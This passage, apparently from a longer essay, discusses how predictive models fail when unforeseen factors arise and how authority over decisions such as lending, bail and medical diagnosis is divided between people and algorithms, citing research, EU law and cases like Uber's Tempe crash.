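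Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from people's searches, underestimated the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009, outside the normal flu season. Google revised it, and it then began to overestimate. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They suspected that this was partly because Google had started suggesting further searches to its users. News about flu may also have led healthy people to look it up. Searches had been a good sign of illness as long as people's other reasons for searching stayed much the same. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

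Konstantinos Katsikopoulos, Gerd Gigerenzer and two colleagues later compared Google's estimates with a rule that predicts this week's share of visits will equal the most recent published share. From 2007 to 2015, the rule's average error was roughly half that of Google Flu Trends.

The simple rule did well because it recovers quickly. If the share of visits doubles from 2 per cent to 4 and stays there, the rule is wrong by two percentage points until the new figure is published, and then it is right again. This happens whatever caused the doubling, even if nobody had thought of it. A complicated model whose assumptions have failed can stay wrong until somebody rebuilds it.

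But the rule reacts only after conditions change, so it can't predict the start of an epidemic, when hospitals most need a warning. It also depends on prompt and accurate results, which a bank doesn't have if it waits months for the first missed payment. Using so little information makes the rule less accurate in stable conditions too. Lazer and colleagues found that combining Google's estimates with the delayed official figures worked better than using either alone, so the searches did contain something useful. Their result suggests correcting a model with recent results where possible, and also checking it against a very simple rule, because a model that does worse than last week's figure has something wrong with it.

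### Safety margins and small steps

Engineers make a bridge strong enough to carry several times the expected weight, so they don't need to name everything that might make it fail. The extra strength helps whether the surprise is a heavier lorry, poor steel or a rusty bolt. The bank could do the same by lending only half of what its model predicts a borrower can repay.

In the loan example, the model's figure was £3,500, so the bank would lend £1,750. The lower amount would give the bank some protection even if it knew nothing about families or pensions. If the link between income and family help weakened gradually, and the amount an average borrower could repay fell by £300 a year, the loan would not become too large for nearly six years. If a pension fund collapsed overnight and the average borrower could repay only £500, the shortfall on each loan would be £1,250 instead of £3,000.

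With this protection, the bank would lose half its interest every year from borrowers who could have repaid £3,500, and those borrowers would get half of what they needed. A margin can also be too small, as LTCM's was, and nobody can calculate the right size without some idea of how large the danger could be.

A margin also protects only against surprises that affect the quantity it covers. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State could have withstood the steady pressure of a much stronger wind than the one that destroyed it in 1940. That wind, of about 40 miles an hour, made the slender deck twist back and forth until it broke. The designers had allowed for steady pressure but not for this twisting, and more strength against steady pressure might not have helped.

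When nobody knows which kind of surprise to expect, it may be better to act in small, reversible steps. The conservationist could first release the moth inside an enclosure. Suppose the cactus keeps spreading while she waits, a loss of 20 units, and the trial has an 80 per cent chance of revealing any serious problem in time to stop. If a problem with a value of −1,000 has a probability of *q*, the trial prevents an average loss of 0.8 × 1,000 × *q*, or 800*q*. The trial is worthwhile if *q* is above 2.5 per cent (20 ÷ 800), and she can work out this threshold without knowing what the problem might be.

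However, the 80 per cent is a guess, and it is probably too high for the worst surprises. A trial can reveal only harm that appears quickly and on a small scale. No experiment with one power station would have shown what burning coal everywhere would do to the climate over a century. Somebody also has to look for unexpected results during the trial, because instruments record only what people set them up to measure.

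Delay can also do harm. A patient who needs an operation today can't have it in small stages over several months, and a family whose mortgage application waits for further checks may lose the house. Some decisions can't be made reversible. Stanislav Petrov, for example, could not report a missile attack provisionally and wait to see what happened.

### An agent that assumes the worst

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter describe an AI agent they designed to take precautions against situations it has not met before. The agent learns from rewards that people give it, and at every step it can either act or let a human mentor act instead. It keeps a very large collection of possible models of the world and assigns each one a probability based on how well that model has predicted events so far.

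To choose a plan, the agent first selects models in order of probability, from most to least probable, until their combined probability reaches a level called *β*. It scores each plan by the lowest reward the plan would earn under any of these models, and picks the plan with the highest score. It then estimates the reward the mentor would earn, and hands the decision to the mentor if that estimate exceeds the plan's score by more than a small random amount.

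Suppose a bank used such an agent, and it had only three models, with the rewards below.

| Model | Probability | Reward for lending | Reward for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past patterns continue | 60% | 10 | 3 |
| A local employer is failing | 30% | 7 | 3 |
| The credit file is badly incomplete | 10% | 1 | 3 |

If *β* is 80 per cent, the agent considers only the first two models, because together they have a probability of 90 per cent. Lending scores 7 and refusing scores 3, so the agent will lend if it expects the mentor to earn 5. If *β* is 95 per cent, it must also include the third model. Lending now scores 1 and refusing still scores 3. Both are below the mentor's 5, so the agent will normally hand over the decision.

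In familiar situations the probable models agree, because they all fit the same experience, and the worst prediction is not much lower than the others. In a new situation the models may disagree widely. The worst prediction is then very low and the agent turns to its mentor, so it doesn't need a separate program to detect strange cases.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the chance of its asking for help falls towards zero. They also proved that, for any event below a chosen level of complexity, there is a setting of *β* that makes it very likely that the agent will never cause the event unless the mentor has already caused it. The designers need only an upper limit on how complex a description of a disaster would be, so the result also covers disasters they haven't described or even thought of.

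This is about as close as a decision rule has come to a guarantee against unnamed dangers, but it depends on the strong assumption that the agent's collection of models already includes the true model of the world. The agent may be unsure which model is true. The proof deals with unawareness by giving the agent a list of models long enough to contain everything. No computer could run the full design, and Cohen worries that any practical approximation might lose the guarantee.

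Caution also makes the agent much less useful. Cohen is unsure how useful it would be if *β* were high enough for people to feel confident that it was safe. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the design, noted that such an agent might always defer to the mentor.

The design assumes that a mentor is available at every step, which is reasonable for a bank but not for a system that has to respond in a fraction of a second. The proofs don't require the mentor to be wise. If she is careless, the agent only has to match her careless standard, and once she has caused a disaster, the guarantee no longer prevents the agent from causing the same one. The agent is most likely to ask for help in new situations, which may be new to the mentor too.

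## How should authority be divided between people and models?

A bank that uses both a loan officer and a model has to decide which of them has the final say, and in which cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a range of arrangements set out by the economist Alex Albright. At one end, people decide without an algorithm, and at the other, the algorithm's output is binding. In between, people see a prediction, sometimes with a recommendation, then decide for themselves. An organisation can also restrict who may override the model and on what grounds, or have the model select which cases go to a person.

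Two of the bank's applicants show how these arrangements deal with a missing factor. One mentions that her plant will close in June, but the form has no field for this. The other has borrowed from twenty lenders in one afternoon, a risk nobody at the bank has thought of.

| Arrangement | The plant closure | The twenty loans |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | The model lends, because nobody hears the news | The model lends |
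| Advice to an officer, who decides | The officer can refuse | The officer lends, unless something makes her uneasy |
| Override only for a stated, checkable fact | The officer phones the employer, then refuses | The officer lends, even if she is uneasy |
| Override only by officers with a proven record | The result depends on which officer the applicant meets | A trusted officer probably lends too |
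| Deferral by the model in unfamiliar cases | The model lends, because the form looks ordinary | The model lends, for the same reason |
| Compulsory human sign-off | The officer can refuse, if she has time to ask questions | The officer probably signs |

None of these arrangements reliably prevents the second loan, so the choice depends mostly on how well each one uses private information and how many needless errors it adds. When the model only advises, the officer has the most freedom to use what she learns, but most bail judges with that freedom did worse than the model.

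Allowing overrides only for checkable facts turns Meehl's broken-leg exception into a rule. The officer writes down the fact, how she confirmed it and why it makes default more likely. The bank can then count how often such overrides prove right, and add a question to the form if the same fact keeps coming up. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a case that needed such an exception. Software for deciding who qualified for a state-funded carer included a question about foot problems. An assessor entered that one person had none because the person was an amputee, a fact anyone could have confirmed.

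The same rule would have stopped Klein's lieutenant from acting on his hunch, because he could not say what was wrong with the burning house. An organisation can partly solve this by letting people delay a decision or request a further check on a hunch, and requiring a fact only for the final override.

Restricting overrides to people with a good record is difficult because some good records are due to luck. Suppose a bank gains from overrides when more than half are right, and 100 loan officers with no skill each make 100 overrides, with an even chance of being right each time. About three officers will be right at least 60 times. The bank would have to test the officers with good records again on new cases. To check their refusals, it would also have to lend to a random few of the applicants they wanted to refuse. Even a record that reflected real skill would mostly cover familiar problems,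 so it would be weak evidence that an officer could detect a new one.

### How a model hands over a case

In deferral, the model decides the cases it is likely to get right and passes the others to a person. Suppose a hospital has a model that looks for fractures in X-rays. A simple version works like this:

1. The model estimates the chance that its own answer is wrong, *m*. If it is 98 per cent confident, *m* is 2 per cent.
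2. The hospital estimates the chance that a doctor would be wrong, *r*, the cost of a mistake, *L*, and the cost of the doctor's time, *c*.
3. The model hands over the X-ray if *mL* is greater than *rL* + *c*, which is the same as saying that *m* is greater than *r* + *c*/*L*.

Suppose doctors are wrong 5 per cent of the time, a mistake costs £2,000 and a doctor's reading costs £100. A doctor's answer then has an expected cost of £200, so a case should go to a doctor when the model's chance of error is above 10 per cent. When the model is 98 per cent confident, the expected cost of its answer is £40 and it should keep the case. When it is 70 per cent confident, the expected cost is £600 and the doctor should take over.

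A more refined method, called learning to defer, uses past decisions to estimate *r* separately for different kinds of case. If doctors misread 2 per cent of children's X-rays and 15 per cent of elderly patients' X-rays, the thresholds become 7 and 20 per cent. An X-ray with an *m* of 10 per cent would go to a doctor if the patient was a child, but not if they were 80.

Suppose a patient has a rare disease, absent from the model's training data, that makes a broken bone look whole. The model is 98 per cent confident that there is no fracture, but in cases like this it is wrong 60 per cent of the time, so the true expected cost of its answer is £1,200. The model still calculates £40 and keeps the case instead of referring it to a person, because the disease has raised the model's chance of error but not the model's estimate of that chance.

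Hospital warning systems have a similar weakness, because they direct staff to some patients and away from others. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital patients but missed 67 per cent of those who had sepsis. A hospital that examined only the flagged patients would have overlooked those cases, and its staff might have started to ignore such frequent alerts.

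One remedy is to send people a random sample of the cases in which the model is confident. Suppose the model handles 50,000 X-rays a year without referring them to a doctor, a factor it leaves out affects 1 per cent of them, and doctors check 2 per cent at random. They will see about ten of the 500 affected X-rays. If they recognise the problem in half of those, they will catch five, and the check will not help the other 495 patients that year. But five similar mistakes may be enough for someone to find the cause, which would protect later patients.

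### Highlighting facts instead of recommending a decision

A loan officer who sees only a 4 per cent chance of default can't tell whether the model has already allowed for trouble at the plant where the applicant works. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) proposes software that picks out a few important facts about each case and leaves the decision to the person. For one applicant, it might show that the whole household's income comes from a single employer. An officer who had read about the plant in the local newspaper would see why that mattered. The software can only select facts already in the file, so it cannot invent one, as a language model writing a summary might.

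Guo and Spiess tested the idea in a simulation, using records of about 1,500 homes in and around Minneapolis and St Paul. Each record listed the price and 43 other characteristics. When the software chose up to ten facts to suit each home, the simulated reader's losses from error were less than half as large as when it showed the same facts for every home. The reader also did better with those facts than with all 43. This can happen because a true fact can mislead. A swimming pool usually suggests an expensive house, so mentioning one could make a reader overvalue a house that is cheap for other reasons.

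No real people took part, and real people may not interpret a selection of facts as the designers expect. Guo and Spiess distinguish a sophisticated reader, who considers why the software selected those facts, from a naive one, who takes them at face value. Suppose the software shows debts only when they are unusually large. If it leaves them out, a sophisticated officer will infer that the applicant's debts are ordinary, but a naive one will guess them from the other facts. Selections designed for sophisticated readers can work very badly for naive ones, so Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers.

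Highlighting gives the officer a better chance to use private information than a bare recommendation does. But the software can only highlight recorded facts, so it would not reveal the plant closure or the twenty loans. Highlighting might even make the officer less likely to ask about them, if she assumed the ten facts on her screen were the only ones that mattered.

### What the law requires

European law requires some human involvement in important decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can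 still put their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

An organisation can't avoid the GDPR's limits on automated decisions (Article 22) by having an employee approve every output without thinking about it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that companies could use its contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

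The EU's AI Act has a more detailed rule for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it safely. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision.

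It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum work. If each person misses 30 per cent of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss only 9 per cent. But if they are looking at the same blurred photograph, they could easily make the same mistake.

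These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already subject to EU safety rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that a system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though separate provisions apply to public authorities.

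*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that Article 14 puts too much of the responsibility for automation bias on the companies that supply AI systems, because the bias also depends on the workplace. A supplier can put a warning in the manual, but it can't give a loan officer more time for each application. Organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to make sure that the people overseeing them are competent, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

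Governments' promises about nuclear weapons have been less formal. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use these weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement, and neither included a way to check compliance.

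The 2022 wording covers more, because it mentions the information leaders base their decision on. A president who decides within minutes from a faulty automatic warning is in control only in a limited sense. In 1983 the Soviet Union had some protection because its radars provided evidence independent of its satellites.

### Oversight that people cannot perform

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 policies on human oversight and argues that people are generally unable to do what these policies ask of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He thinks the policies do harm by creating a false sense of security and helping agencies justify using faulty algorithms. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule", with many cases to review.

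Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the proposal before the agency could adopt it. This seems a better response to the evidence than abandoning oversight. Pennsylvania's hotline screeners had accurate records to help them make up for wrong scores. Under Green's proposal, an office that wanted to remove those records would have to show that its staff could still catch mistakes.

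The anthropologist Madeleine Elish is concerned that human operators take the blame when automated systems they only partly control fail. She calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone". In her analogy, the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

A crash in Arizona illustrates her point. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. American accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside marked crossings. The company relied on a test driver to intervene, but the driver was looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment,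 while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

The driver deserved some of the blame, since she would probably have seen Herzberg if she had been watching the road. But the investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers from becoming complacent. People predictably fail at watching a car that nearly always drives itself correctly. Uber required human oversight, but this did not make up for the missing factor.

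Fear of blame also affects decisions. A judge may face criticism if a defendant she releases commits a crime, but nobody can show that a defendant she jailed would have behaved well. In early 2011, 90 per cent of cases in Kentucky had low or moderate risk scores, yet judges released defendants without money bail in only 32 per cent of those cases. That June the state legislature recommended releasing everyone in these two groups without money bail.

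Albright compared defendants who scored 13, who now had a recommendation for release, with those who scored 14, who had none. McKay reports that lenient decisions rose by 50 per cent just below this cutoff and did not change just above it. Judges learned nothing new about the defendants from the scores. Albright thinks judges became more lenient because the legislature would now share the blame for a bad outcome. If so, an organisation that holds people responsible only for the overrides that go wrong will discourage good overrides as well as bad ones.

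### Is preferring a human decider a prejudice?

In *Robophobia*, the legal scholar Woods argues that people hold machines to an unfairly high standard. Some patients prefer a human doctor even after hearing that a computer would be more effective. Woods accepts that they may take that risk for themselves, but points out that such choices often harm other people. He imagines a man who chooses a human doctor for his child, drives himself to work although a self-driving car would be safer, and trusts his own intuition about loans over his bank's algorithm.

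Woods recommends asking whether a machine does better than the person it would replace, rather than whether it ever makes mistakes. He would also reverse the burden of proof, so that machines do a job unless someone can show that people do it better. In some settings he would consider banning people from intervening, because their interference can cancel out the benefits of automation. He suggests that full automation may sometimes be safest, followed by a person working alone, with a mixture of person and machine the most dangerous.

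The comparison Woods recommends is sensible, but it doesn't always support his examples. He contrasts the reaction to Herzberg's death, after which the governor stopped Uber's tests, with the lack of reaction to the 1,010 people who died in crashes involving human drivers in Arizona in 2018. But American drivers were covering more than 80 million miles for each death, and Uber's test cars had covered only a few million miles in total. One death was too few to estimate the test cars' risk precisely, but it was a good reason to suspect they were more dangerous than ordinary cars.

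A mixture of person and machine is not usually the worst option. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined support Woods's case for full automation when the machine is clearly better, but not his suggestion that adding a machine to a human decision tends to make the decision worse.

Woods would even accept a machine that is worse than a person if there is good reason to expect it to improve quickly. This could save lives over several years, but it would harm some people in the meantime, and the benefit would go to others. He also concedes that an algorithm is the wrong choice if people are unwilling to say exactly what they want it to achieve. That would rule out automating many of the decisions in which people most value discretion.

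### Reasons and appeals

Woods rejects the idea that people have a right to a human decision-maker, but they may still have a right to know why a decision went against them and to challenge it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that large organisations introduced formal procedures because individual officials could be arbitrary. These procedures often require officials to give reasons and let people get mistakes corrected. An organisation that replaces its officials with software still has power over people's lives, so it should not be able to drop these protections just because the software is accurate.

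Even if a model is right 99 per cent of the time, an applicant it wrongly refuses needs a way to show that it made a mistake. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices of theft or fraud on the basis of faulty accounting software. Many had insisted that the missing money was a computer error, but the Post Office maintained that its system was reliable. Investigators, lawyers and judges were all involved, but the accused also needed access to information about the software's faults and someone willing to act on it.

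A reason has to be specific to be useful. An applicant can do little if the bank tells her only that her score was too low, but if it tells her that it counted three missed payments in March, she can produce receipts showing that she made them. A right of appeal also brings in private information from the person who knows most about the case and has the strongest motive to provide it.

Having people review only appeals can take less time than having them check every application. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications, its model refuses 1,500, and 150 people appeal. Spending two hours on each appeal would take 300 hours. Spending ten minutes on every application would take nearly 1,700 hours, and ten minutes may be too short to discover anything.

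Appeals reveal only decisions that were too harsh. Nobody appeals against a loan that they should not have received, so the bank would not hear about those mistakes. A defendant can challenge a decision to jail him, but the person he might attack if released doesn't know there is anything to challenge. People who lack time, confidence or good advice are also less likely to appeal. An organisation therefore still needs to check a random sample of cases in which nobody has complained.

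### Who will notice the next missing factor?

All these safeguards depend on people who know the work well enough to recognise a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation tends to weaken this ability. Designers automate routine work and expect a person to take over when something unusual happens, but by then the person has had little practice.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this among doctors in a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They studied colonoscopies, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. Doctors there still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months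 afterwards, the rate in examinations without AI was 22.4 per cent.

If the AI caused the whole difference, doctors working without it missed adenomas they would previously have found in about one patient in 17. But the study covered 1,443 unaided examinations by 19 doctors, and nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive.

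Some skills decline faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator with some of the automation turned off. Most could still control the aircraft and read its instruments fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position and working out what had gone wrong when an instrument failed. Those mental skills are closer to what someone needs to notice a missing factor.

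Woods accepts that automation has made some pilots complacent and left them with a poorer understanding of their aircraft, which may have contributed to serious accidents, but argues that it has still made flying much safer overall. That is a strong argument for automation in aviation, where investigators examine each crash in detail and airlines can correct the cause. The argument is weaker for lending or social work, where a fault may continue for years without anyone investigating it.

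Deferral could make the loss of skill worse, because doctors would see only the cases that were difficult for the model. Klein's lieutenant and the nurses who spotted infections in newborn babies relied on their knowledge of ordinary cases. If software had monitored the babies and alerted the nurses only when it detected a known sign, the nurses would have had much less chance to discover new signs.

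An organisation can preserve these skills by having people do some of the work without help, but they will make some mistakes that the AI would have prevented. Suppose AI raises the proportion of patients in whom doctors find an adenoma from 28 to 34 per cent. A hospital that reserved 500 examinations a year for unaided practice would miss adenomas in about 30 more patients a year. It could avoid this by having doctors examine each patient unaided first and then check again with the AI turned on. The second look would take extra time, but it would give the hospital a record of what the doctors had found and the AI had missed. This would work only if the doctors made a real effort the first time, and they might not if they knew that the AI was about to check.
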